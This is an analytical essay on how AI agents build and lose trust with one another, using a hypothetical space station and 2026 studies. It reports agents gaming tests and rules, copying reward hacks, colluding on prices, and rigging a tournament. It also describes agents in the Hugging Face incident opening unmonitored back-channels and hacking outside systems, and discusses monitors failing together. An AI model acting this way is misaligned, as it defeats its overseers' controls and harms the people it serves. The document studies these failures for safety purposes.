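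Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, tested nine strategies, each a short document in plain English rather than code. The strategies took turns deciding whether to split a sum equally with another player or keep all of it. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' documents and applied the decider's strategy. Strategies that shared with cooperators and took from exploiters did best, and the two that ignored the other player's document came last. By contrast, Glass recounts that in an open tournament in 2013, where programs received each other's source code, the top three ignored it and played at random.

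A program that shares only with exact copies of itself fails when the wording changes. Strategies written in plain English avoid this problem, but a reader can misjudge them. Even players that read each other's strategies correctly may not cooperate. One of the nine strategies refused to share with anyone who was generous to exploiters. Another treated each player as that player would treat someone who always shares. Both were meant to protect cooperation, but they took from each other because each correctly identified the other's rule as one it was meant to punish.

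### What carries over to neural networks

Reading a large model's billions of weights is much harder than reading a short program. Cooper and colleagues think proofs about a large neural network may be difficult or impossible to find. So two real agents will only partly know each other.

Duclaux and colleagues studied how much eight simple programs needed to know about each other to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Each program received a signal that removed some fraction of its uncertainty about which program it faced. It cooperated only if it was confident enough that it would cooperate with its partner under full information. When the programs required 80 percent confidence, every equilibrium was mutual defection if the signal removed 47 percent of the uncertainty or slightly less. At 48 percent, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs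 that required certainty cooperated only when they could identify their partner exactly. These thresholds are specific to the eight programs, but they suggest that a small improvement in inspection can sometimes make a large difference to cooperation.

They also prove that inspection adds no stable outcomes to the original game if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other player sees. The usefulness of an inspection method therefore depends on how well it reveals changes in behaviour.

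Comparing hashes of two models' weights is the closest equivalent to the exact-copy program. It is equally brittle, because rounding the weights to save memory changes the hash even if the model behaves almost as before.

Running the partner on test cases requires no understanding of its weights. But a partner can behave well on test inputs and differently on all others. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing can deter opportunism only if the partner cannot tell real inputs from tests, and connect this to the worry that AI models recognise when someone is evaluating them. A partner can also pass a misleading test in good faith. If the engineers' drills always used confirmed faults, the power agent would report every one and still leave unconfirmed faults out of its summaries.

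Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can reveal what they intend to do. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents running three leading models write a private plan, make a public announcement and then act, over ten rounds of six games. When agents acted against their announcements, they had usually written in the private plan that they would, and in the conditions with the most deception they had done so more than 90 percent of the time. A partner that could read the plans would have had warning of most broken promises.

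But these plans were private, and an agent that expects its partner to read its reasoning may write something different. The same model also ranged from perfect honesty to almost constant deviation depending on the game, so a partner would have to check its reasoning in each new situation. Explanations can mislead even without deceit. When Kundu and colleagues showed models another model's decisions without its reasoning, the models' estimates of similarity fell.

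Interpretability researchers try to read a model's internal values directly. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in those values, such as one that tends to accompany answers the model treats as false. Duclaux and colleagues expect such tools to help agents reason about one another, but their experiments involve only toy programs. A probe would also need access to the partner's internal values, which the partner's developer may not grant, and it detects only what its designers trained it to detect. A probe for false statements might have found nothing wrong with the power agent's summary, because everything in it was true.

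### The dangers of being readable

An agent that exposes its internals helps a hostile partner plan against it. Someone with a full copy of the life-support agent could try thousands of messages on the copy until one made it give up its reserve power, and then send that message to the real agent. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, agents with orders to deceive did a milder version of this, often using their access to write programs that targeted a weakness in the opponent's previous code. An agent's instructions and memory may also contain its principal's secrets.

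Even when openness works, it may make the agents harder to oversee. Operators sometimes use one AI system to check another, and Duclaux and colleagues warn that two systems that can predict each other well may collude more easily. If the station's operators counted on each agent to report the other's mistakes, the agents might instead learn that each would keep quiet as long as the other did. The researchers therefore argue that designers should control how much agents can learn about each other, rather than assume that more is better.

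An isolated machine could reduce these risks by holding both agents' files, running an agreed test on them and releasing only the answer. Neither agent would receive a copy of the other or be able to use the machine to ask further questions.

### Same weights, different instructions

The station's agents run copies of one model, so they would pass the simplest inspection, a check that their weights match. But matching weights would not have revealed the missing fault report to the life-support agent. Suppose the model reports 99 percent of faults when nothing forbids it, and 30 percent of faults start out unconfirmed. A life-support agent that predicted its partner's behavior from its own would expect to hear about 99 of every 100 faults. The power agent, instructed to withhold unconfirmed faults, would promptly report only about 69.

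Kundu and colleagues note that an exact copy of an agent would need the same surrounding software and prompts as well as the same model, and that such copies are rare. The power agent's instruction and its record of earlier false alarms were both outside its model's weights.

Having the same model does make a much better test possible. The engineers could load a fresh copy with the power agent's instructions, notes and tools, give it an unconfirmed fault and see whether its daily summary mentions the fault. They would run the test perhaps 20 times, because the model's output is partly random. This would be a practical form of Oesterheld's simulation, and it would probably have exposed the omission before any real fault occurred. But the engineers would have to think of testing an unconfirmed fault, and they would have to repeat the test whenever the instructions changed and from time to time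 as the agent's notes accumulated.

The power agent's operators might refuse to share the instruction, since they adopted it after false alarms had led to needless shutdowns. Research on program equilibrium offers a possible compromise. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* studies players with private information who use programs to commit to actions and disclosures that depend on the other players' programs. The power agent could share unconfirmed faults on condition that the life-support agent's program never ordered a shutdown because of one. The life-support agent would get enough warning to plan its scrubber schedule, and the power agent's operators would no longer have a reason to keep the faults private.

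## The case for rules and third parties

A conditional promise to share unconfirmed faults helps the station only if both agents can be held to it. Programs that read each other's code can enforce such a promise themselves, but people usually rely on outside institutions. Someone who buys a used car from a stranger has a written contract, a court that can order a refund, and a seller who wants to keep a good name. The buyer doesn't need to know the seller's character, because these protections limit how much the buyer can lose if the seller is dishonest.

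Supporters of this view argue that AI systems could have the same protection. A track record takes time to build and a developer may refuse inspection, but two agents that have never met can accept the same rules immediately. Rules can also work between agents with different aims. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, points out that the designer of a platform for AI agents may have little control over what those agents want. The designer can still change the situation in which they meet.

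### How a contract changes the payoffs

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, use a small prisoner's dilemma in which both players score 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. A player who defects alone scores 3 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose the players sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other t points. If both defect, the payments cancel out. A player's scores are then:

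| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | t |
| Player defects | 3 − t | 1 |

Against a cooperating partner, defecting scores 3 − t and cooperating scores 2, so defecting has no advantage once t is at least 1. The threshold is the same against a defector, where cooperating scores t and defecting scores 1. With a penalty of 1.5, cooperating scores half a point more whatever the partner does, so neither player needs to judge the other's honesty.

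Unreliable enforcement requires a larger penalty. If the third party detects a defection and collects the payment with probability e, the penalty must be at least 1/e points. The minimum is 2 points if half of all defections go unpunished, and 10 points if nine in ten do.

In the station's battery repair, neither agent wants to exploit the other, so a contract would serve as insurance. Suppose an agent that hedges while its partner relies has to pay the partner t points. Relying then makes sense if the partner will rely with a probability of at least

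(32 − t)/40

Without a payment, this is the original threshold of 0.8. A payment of only 2 points lowers it to 0.75, so the life-support agent's estimate of 0.765, which was too low for the repair to go ahead, is now high enough. The power agent's threshold also falls, which gives the life-support agent a reason to raise its estimate further.

The payment has to matter to the agents' goals. At the station, it might be energy from the hedging agent's own reserve. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that such transfers are often impossible. A contract may then have to bind the agents' operators, who have money to lose.

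### Mediators, leaders and common principals

A mediator can work without payments. Each player either acts for itself or delegates its choice to the mediator, whose plan both can read in advance. In the dilemma above, the mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Two players who delegate score 2 each, and a player who delegates alone is as protected as one who defects.

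At the station, a small control program could disconnect the bank and slow the scrubbers, but only after both agents had authorised the repair. An agent that authorised it alone would score 2, the same as if it had hedged. Authorising the repair would therefore never be worse than hedging, however much the agent doubted its partner.

Shared reputation gives players a reason to cooperate with partners they may never meet again, because a player who cheats one partner can expect others to hear of it. But the record must show whom each player was dealing with, or a player who refuses to cooperate with a known cheat will look like a cheat too.

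A designated leader can set priorities before the agents act, and a common principal can settle their disputes and change the instructions that caused them. In Anthropic's staged conflicts, some agents asked for a human when they made a truce. At the station, someone with authority over both teams could turn the conditional promise into a rule that the power agent shares unconfirmed faults and the life-support agent never orders a shutdown because of one.

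### Contracts compared with repetition

CoopEval, which its authors presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, compares how well language models use some of these devices. The models played four games:

- The prisoner's dilemma described above.
- A public goods game, in which three players each choose whether to contribute to a shared benefit.
- A trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the return.
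- The traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and gain by slightly undercutting each other.

The six models, all from 2024 and 2025, were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues told each to maximise its own points. They ran every combination of models three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

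Under repetition, the same players met again with a probability of 0.8 after each round and saw what had happened in the last three rounds. Under reputation, players changed partners every round. A short version showed the new partner's recent dealings, and a long version also showed those of its former partners. For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a mediator or contract, the players voted, and each then decided whether to use the winning proposal.

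The score is 0 when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulated population in which the models that scored well became more common.

| Device | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, long version | 0.23 | not tested |
| Reputation, short version | 0.32 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
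| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts did clearly better than repetition in the mixed population, but the difference almost disappeared after selection. Agents that handle repeated dealings well may therefore gain little from a contract, and repetition doesn't need anyone to enforce it.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the long version of reputation can all sustain full cooperation in these games, as long as further rounds are likely enough for the devices that depend on them. They note that universal defection remains an equilibrium too. They suggest that the devices differ in practice because some are easier to understand. A contract states the new incentives outright, and a mediator leaves a player only the choice of whether to delegate, but devices that rely on a partner's history require the player to interpret it. The models interpreted histories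 badly. Under reputation, they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history.

Contracts benefited some models more than others. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. An agent's principal might reasonably want to approve the terms before the agent accepts them.

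Contracts were also less effective in a separate test with a stag hunt, the game closest to the station's situation. They were the only device that did not solve the problem for GPT-4o and the Qwen model, perhaps because the added terms confused weaker models. Current models would probably handle the terms better, but a mediator still seems the simpler choice for the battery repair.

These scores apply only to a perfectly reliable third party, because the experiment's software carried out every contract and every mediator's plan. Tewolde also cautions that the scores cover only one or two versions of each device, and that the reputation systems gave the models no shared norm for judging a partner's history.

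### What shared reputations can support

Reputation did much better in another design. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built a system called RepuNet and tested it on 20 agents running GPT-4o mini. After each meeting, an agent wrote short assessments of its partner and itself, each with a score from −1 to 1. It could share its opinion of the partner with other agents as gossip, and it decided whether to stay in contact with the partner.

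The agents faced a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme, and an investment game in which one agent could keep more of the proceeds than it had promised. The table shows how often they cooperated in the last five rounds.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
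| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Most of the improvement came from the agents' own assessments, and gossip added only 2 to 4 percentage points. In the energy-saving scenario, about 90 percent of the gossip was positive, so warnings about bad partners may not have spread far.

RepuNet's agents could also avoid partners with bad reputations, and those partners ended up isolated. CoopEval's players had to accept whichever partner came next, which may explain part of the difference in results. The station's two agents cannot avoid each other either, so RepuNet's high scores are weak evidence about them.

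Agents from different companies would need somewhere to publish their ratings. ERC-8004 is a standard for registries of AI agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. It launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except the agent's owner and authorised operators can rate it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 ratings on three blockchains (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base) up to May 13.

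Most of the registered agents were not functioning services. Only 3 percent on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had a valid registration file that listed a service.

The ratings were no better. Reviewers used different scales even under the same label, so an average could mix scores out of 5 with scores out of 100. Some used the rating field to record revenue in dollars. The registry also accepts numbers of almost any size, which lets one reviewer move an average anywhere. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single new rating of

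(n + 1)τ − nm

changes the average to τ. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, so one rating of about −155,000 would lower its average to zero. The median cost of such manipulation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains.

Xiong and colleagues also looked for groups of accounts that appeared to act together under one controller. They flagged 74 percent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 91 percent on Base. After they removed these reviewers' ratings, 16 percent of the rated agents on Ethereum, 78 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 87 percent on Base had no valid ratings left. They conclude that the registry, as it stood in May, could not serve as a trust signal.

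The standard's designers had anticipated part of this. They warned in the specification against averaging everyone's ratings and expected users to choose which reviewers to count. But no system for rating the reviewers existed yet, and a planned registry of independent checks was not running.

Better arithmetic would help only a little. The beta formula, for example, counts each rating as at most one success or failure, so no single rating could ruin a long record. If the registry limited ratings to between 0 and 100, halving that agent's average would take about 1,550 false zeros. At Base's median cost of $0.0027 per rating, that would come to about $4. The registry would do better to count only ratings that come with proof of a real transaction. ERC-8004 lets reviewers attach proof of payment but does not require it. Even if it did, dishonest agents could build up ratings by trading with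 each other.

### Which fixes help a group

Contracts and reputations matter most when agents have different aims, as they often do when they serve different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested such groups in 77 scenarios with up to five models. Each agent acted for one user, and all the users drew on the same resource. For comparison, a single coordinator agent served all the users.

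The scenarios covered four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers trying to merge their code before a deadline, urgent patients seeking appointments at a full clinic, and friends or colleagues placing a joint order or booking. The coordinator did better on average in all four. The figures below are for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

| Setting | Measure | Coordinator | Separate agents |
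|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Code merging | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the joint orders, the coordinator met a particular user's request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

A leader helped most with the computing budget. In larger groups, many agents never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that did anything fell from 66 percent in groups of four to 10 percent in groups of sixteen. Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent with no jobs of its own. Every version of the lead improved the result, including those that could only give advice. Leads told to rank the jobs by value did better than the coordinator in groups of four and eight, but not in groups of sixteen. The groups apparently needed someone to set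 priorities more than someone with the power to enforce them.

In the code-merging setting, the result rose to 97 percent with a lead who knew the release manager's priorities and dropped the last item. But Opus 5 agents that knew those priorities did about as well without a lead.

Clear instructions also solved most of the clinic's problem. Agents often booked urgent patients for a later day or offered an alternative such as a waiting list, even when they had facts showing the urgency. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to book before ending the call. Opus 5's success rate rose from 71 to 95 percent, well above the coordinator's. With most models, agents that could not message each other did at least as well as those that could, probably because they could all read the same patient notes.

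The joint orders needed a different remedy. Agents almost always sent their user's request to the agent placing the order, but it reached that agent's context in time in only 47 to 67 percent of cases. The researchers reran orders that had failed. With Opus 5, trying again without changes met the request 46 percent of the time, and allowing only a lead to place the order met it 47 percent of the time. Blocking the order in software until the agent had read its messages raised the rate to 73 percent.

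At the station, a leader would not have helped the life-support agent if the power agent had still kept the fault from both of them. A rule requiring agents to disclose faults would address that failure more directly.

Rules can also conflict with efficiency. In the computing setting, agents running GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A rule against interfering with another user's jobs would protect each user but might reduce total value, and the agents' principals may disagree about which matters more.

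Not every group can have a coordinator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes agents that act for different people or organisations, keep their principals' instructions and interests private, and cannot access each other's files. A coordinator would need every agent to share that information, but contracts or mediators can work with much less.

### When the third party is wrong

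A third party can protect two agents only if it is trustworthy. A faulty mediator could disconnect the station's battery bank while the scrubbers were still running at full speed, which would harm both agents. A common principal can also cause trouble, since the station's breach began with an instruction from the power agent's operators. Reid and colleagues treat failures in the systems an organisation uses to govern its agents as a separate category of risk. They add that failures that can occur within a single organisation, such as miscoordination and the spread of errors, can also occur when several organisations are involved.

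Supporters reply that one third party is easier to check than many partners. Ten agents form 45 pairs, but all of them could use the same mediator. The mediator for the battery repair could be a short program that can do only one task. Unlike a large language model, such a program is simple enough for engineers to analyse completely, and attestation can show that that program is the one running.

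Important disputes could go to a panel. If each of three arbiters is wrong 5 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong about 0.7 percent of the time. The errors would not be independent if the arbiters were copies of one model, or if all three relied on the power agent's account of what happened.

### Gaps in the contract

No contract can list everything that might happen on a mission. Even with a rule like "Report every fault", the station's agents could disagree about whether one odd voltage reading is a fault. An arbiter could settle the question later, after the life-support agent had made its plans.

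Large penalties don't solve this problem and may cause the false alarms that operators wanted to avoid. Suppose the power agent loses 20 points for omitting a fault that proves to be real and 1 point for each false alarm. It should then report anything with more than about a 5 percent chance of being a fault. For readings just above that level, it would send about 20 false alarms for each real fault.

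Economists call a contract incomplete when it leaves some events uncovered. Such a contract can still work if it specifies who decides in those cases. The station's contract could let the life-support agent decide whether an ambiguous reading belongs in the summary, since that agent bears the risk of not knowing. The ban on shutdowns would limit the harm if the agent asked for too much.

### When contact is lost

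A dispute may arise when the station has lost contact with its operators. A ruling that arrives after six hours is useless if a leak leaves 20 minutes to act. Supporters of rules reply that the operators can settle beforehand who decides in their absence. For example:

1. The operators' authority lasts for one hour at a time. Each renewal appears in a log that both agents read.
2. If the hour ends without a renewal, authority passes to the crew member on duty.
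3. If that person does not answer within two minutes, the life-support agent decides anything that affects the crew's air within the next hour. The power agent decides everything else.
4. Neither agent may lock the other out of shared controls. Both record their reasons, and the operators review the decisions and apply any penalties when contact returns.

The fixed expiry time prevents a dangerous disagreement about whether contact has failed. If each agent judged this for itself, one might take charge while the other, whose link still worked, waited for orders. Instead, both can check a shared log for a missing renewal and reach the same conclusion, as long as the log is working.

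Naming one decision maker also saves time. In the earlier leak example, the agents missed the deadline because each checked the other's work. If the life-support agent had the authority to decide, the power agent could reroute power when ordered to, without a second check. The life-support agent might choose badly because it knows less about the batteries, but the two agents would at least not take contradictory actions.

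Penalties imposed only after contact returns are less effective. If the records have an 80 percent chance of surviving, the smallest penalty that stops defection in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma rises from 1 to 1.25. No later penalty would deter an agent that expected the records to be lost.

In the clinic and code-merging results, written instructions alone brought the groups above the coordinator's level, which gives some support to rules that agents follow without outside help. But Paliskara and colleagues chose their remedies after studying how the groups had failed, while the station's operators would have to write their rules before the emergency. Drills would reveal some gaps in the rules, and for the rest the most useful rule is probably one that establishes who decides.

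## The case for staying wary

Records, checks and contracts can help two agents rely on each other more, but supporters of wariness doubt that this always benefits the people the agents work for. Agents that trust each other readily can pass on errors, excuse each other's misconduct, or work together against those people's wishes. If the life-support agent accepted every summary from the power agent, it would repeat the power agent's mistakes, and neither would alert the crew.

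On this view, an agent should keep checking even a partner with an excellent record and limit the damage any one report could do.

### When two checkers fail together

Suppose that two agents check the station's fault reports and each misses 10 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error only 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If they always fail together, both miss it 10 percent of the time, and the second checker adds nothing. In general, if each misses a proportion m of errors and their misses have a correlation of ρ,

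proportion that both miss = m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

Real models are far from independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compares three leading models from different developers as judges of other models' answers. Each was 91 to 93 percent accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that correlation, about 6 percent of errors would get past both of the station's checkers.

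Agreement between such judges is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose two judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, they are right 98.8 percent of the time when they agree. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, that figure falls to 93.4 percent, so the second opinion adds little.

Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models had more closely correlated errors. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third by chance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of older models from three developers, although some of the answers may have been in the models' training data.

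In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different family. That may help when something in a shared environment misleads many copies of one model. But in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, judges from different developers shared about as many errors as judges from the same developer. A voltmeter or a short program would probably be a better second checker at the station than another language model, because it fails for different reasons.

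Similar agents also tend to make the same choices. It did little harm when 18 of 30 agents gave their code branches the same name, but Anthropic saw more harmful examples. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other all settled on one strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's score. Agents sharing a job queue with limited capacity flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 of the 2.4 million it received.

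Anthropic expects more variety in real deployments, where agents have different histories and often different models. Different histories can therefore protect a mission as well as cause misunderstandings. NASA gave the Shuttle a backup program from a different company for a similar reason.

### How two reviewers stop reviewing

Agents can make the same mistakes without any contact, but working together can also teach them to stop checking. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of agents over ten episodes. In each episode, both agents completed a task and then accepted or rejected the other's work. The rule allowed them to accept it only after reading the other's complete work log. But the logs ran to thousands of characters and the agents could exchange only about 1,000, so the rule always required them to reject.

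After each verdict, the agents learned whether the work was correct, which it was in 87 percent of cases. A verdict that matched the truth earned 10 points. Accepting without the log earned 8.7 points on average and rejecting earned 1.3, so an agent that followed the rule and rejected such work was usually told its verdict was wrong. Agents running the Qwen3.6-27B model began writing private notes that relaxed the rule. Both agents accepted without the log in 65 percent of episodes, although nobody had told them to cheat and neither needed to deceive the other.

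The incentive to accept work without evidence grows as partners become more competent, because the work is good more often. Luo and colleagues calculate that with a partner that is right 87 percent of the time, the extra penalty for accepting bad work would have to exceed 11 times the reward for a correct verdict to remove this incentive. They instead trained the model with a reward that penalised acceptance without the log even when the work was good. This reduced joint acceptance without evidence to 1 percent of episodes, with no detectable loss in task performance. The trained agents accepted work as often as before when they received the full log.

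The untrained agents were usually right about each other's work, so their trust was not wildly miscalibrated. But they disregarded their principals' decision about how much evidence to require. If one bad result in eight could kill the crew, the principals would have good reason for a strict rule, and two agents should not be able to relax it by agreeing with each other.

### When a peer's misconduct looks like permission

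An agent may also treat its partner's conduct as a guide to what is allowed. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so no correct solution could pass it. The agents had instructions to report such a problem and were forbidden to write code just to satisfy the test. The preprint covers 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna.

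Of the agents that worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. Among those that saw a cheat labeled "accepted", 94 percent also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. In one experiment, adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives other agents both permission and a working method, and that they can still learn the method from a rejected one.

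The effect can outlast the task. When agents moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent of those that had seen a cheat accepted earlier in the conversation cheated, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. Among fresh agents that took over with only their predecessor's notes, 39 percent cheated. Restarting an agent at the station with a short handover might therefore remove some bad habits it had picked up from its partner.

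Agents can also learn good conduct from one another. When an unlabelled record included one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest teammate and to 2 after two warnings. Warnings worked much less well once the record had marked the cheat as accepted. An agent that ignored all its peers would resist bad examples but miss these warnings.

The results varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

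### The Hugging Face incident

A much more serious case occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. OpenAI meant them to work in isolation, but they found a way to exchange messages, and many then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the incident for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were trying to get a passing score.

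OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that acknowledged in its written reasoning that the attack was outside its task, but then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another agent paused over possible harm, then went ahead after a peer wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI lists four patterns that contributed to the incident, one of which was agents adopting goals from one another.

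An agent can deserve its partner's trust while acting against the wishes of the people responsible for both. Many of these agents were excellent partners to each other. They shared discoveries without asking for anything in return, and some risked their own tasks to get information for the rest. One agent promised to run an experiment that was likely to ruin its chances, then tried to delay it, but apparently went ahead after another agent urged it to keep its promise.

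The incident was not a controlled experiment, so how much the agents influenced each other by example can only be inferred. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI systems listed information about the scoring system as a motive for 97 agents and helping peers or the group for 21, but the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully. An agent's written reasoning may also omit the real cause of its behaviour. Anderson adds that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that found it may have been unusually ready to accept an excuse.

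The agents also ran without many of the usual safeguards. OpenAI later found that the instructions and surrounding software in its public product could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The company believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training agents to work in teams.

Some agents refused to take part. Others objected to particular tactics while continuing to hack. For example, one agent vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset, and the proposing agent complied. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did. In the transcripts they searched, only three to six agents considered alerting people outside the group, and none did. Some saw no easy way to report the problem, so wariness may do little good unless an agent has someone to report to.

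### Cheats and whistleblowers among 100 agents

*Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026), a Google DeepMind study from September, describes agents both spreading a cheat and exposing it. In the study, 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems, with a public message board, private messages and a shared library of accepted proofs. Their instructions forbade cheating, but a problem closed to all other agents once one proof was accepted, so an honest agent could lose it to a faster agent that cheated.

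After the agents had correctly solved 37 problems, one of them found a way to exploit a weakness in the automated proof checker. The method spread through the library and private messages in about 27 minutes, and agents used it to claim the other 34 problems. According to Kumari, 9 percent of the agents became exploiters, and another 5 percent joined them after first following the rules. Whistleblowers made up 24 percent, and the remaining 62 percent never learned of the cheat. Most of the agents that knew about it were therefore honest.

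The whistleblowers examined suspicious proofs, warned others on the board and in private messages, filed formal complaints and proposed better checks. But they could not remove a false proof, reopen a problem or block a cheat, and nobody monitored the complaints in real time.

The study supports the wary view because agents that inspected accepted proofs caught what the checker had missed. It also supports the case for communication, since whistleblowers found the cheat in the shared library and exposed it through the same channels the cheating agents used. Cutting those channels would have slowed the cheat but also blocked the warnings. Supporters of rules can add that the honest agents needed authority more than they needed suspicion.

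The DeepMind researchers oppose simply cutting agents off from each other. The Indian Express quotes them arguing that this encourages agents to set up unmonitored back-channels, and that designers should offer attractive channels that people can audit. The agents in the Hugging Face incident created such a back-channel, but neither the incident nor the researchers' argument shows how often agents with a good official channel would still create a secret one.

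### Wariness without hostility

Wariness need not lead to the spirals and lockouts that make mistrust dangerous, because an agent can rely less on a partner without attacking it or interfering with its work. In Anthropic's staged conflicts, agents that took each other for saboteurs soon committed sabotage themselves. The life-support agent, by contrast, can measure voltages itself and keep a larger oxygen reserve without weakening the power agent. Secretly charging its backup cells from the shared supply would be interference, because it would weaken the batteries that the power agent has to manage.

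The partner may mistake caution for distrust, so routine checks work better than sudden ones. If the life-support agent has always checked one report in ten at random, a check doesn't reveal its current opinion of the power agent. Precautions that limit losses can also encourage cooperation, as a larger oxygen reserve would in the battery repair.

Wariness can also be selective. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which doesn't require them to doubt everything a peer reports. The life-support agent could accept the power agent's voltage readings and still refuse a request to hide a fault from the operators.

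### When cooperation becomes collusion

Two agents collude when they cooperate in a way that defeats rules or controls meant to protect people. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents with the same costs sold goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched prices to the penny without direct communication, by watching a public list. The similarity that helps agents cooperate without talking may also help them collude.

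These prices were visible to everyone, so openness alone does not prevent collusion. The sellers' principals might even have approved, because the buyers bore the cost. Openness does let a regulator or another outsider notice the pattern and object.

Even a peaceful settlement between agents can be a problem for their principals. In several of Anthropic's staged conflicts, agents running Mythos 5 held a performance tournament to decide which programming language to use. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the others gave up on their users' instructions. The tournament ended a damaging conflict, but the losing agents' users had not agreed to be bound by the result.

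### Should people see every repair?

Some would say trust repair between AI systems should always be visible to people, because two systems can restore trust privately at people's expense. Suppose the power agent offers to share every unconfirmed fault if the life-support agent hides the earlier omission from the operators. The two agents would have good grounds to rely on each other again, but the operators would not learn that their instruction had caused a breach, and they might give the same instruction to agents at other stations. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, too, the agents' decisions to relax the rule first appeared in private notes.

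The opposing view is that people cannot supervise every repair, and that trying could make matters worse. Two busy agents may correct hundreds of garbled messages and small mistakes a day. If each correction needed approval, urgent work would stop and the operators would probably start approving without reading. An agent that expected its operators to punish every mistake it admitted would also have a reason to admit fewer. Anderson warns that if bad behaviour still earns a high reward, adding a monitor pressures models to hide that behaviour better.

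The two answers conflict less if people can inspect every repair but need to approve only some. The agents could log all of them, and software could alert the operators to any that would change an instruction, a permission or what people are told. Those repairs would wait for approval except in an emergency. The operators would then see the power agent's offer before it took effect, while a corrected voltage reading would only be logged.

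Someone must also be responsible for acting on the alerts. In late May, one team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board, but the leaders who responded to a related security problem in early July did not know about the board. Their repairs incidentally cleared it, and the agents built another within days.

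## Whether suspicion or credulity does more damage

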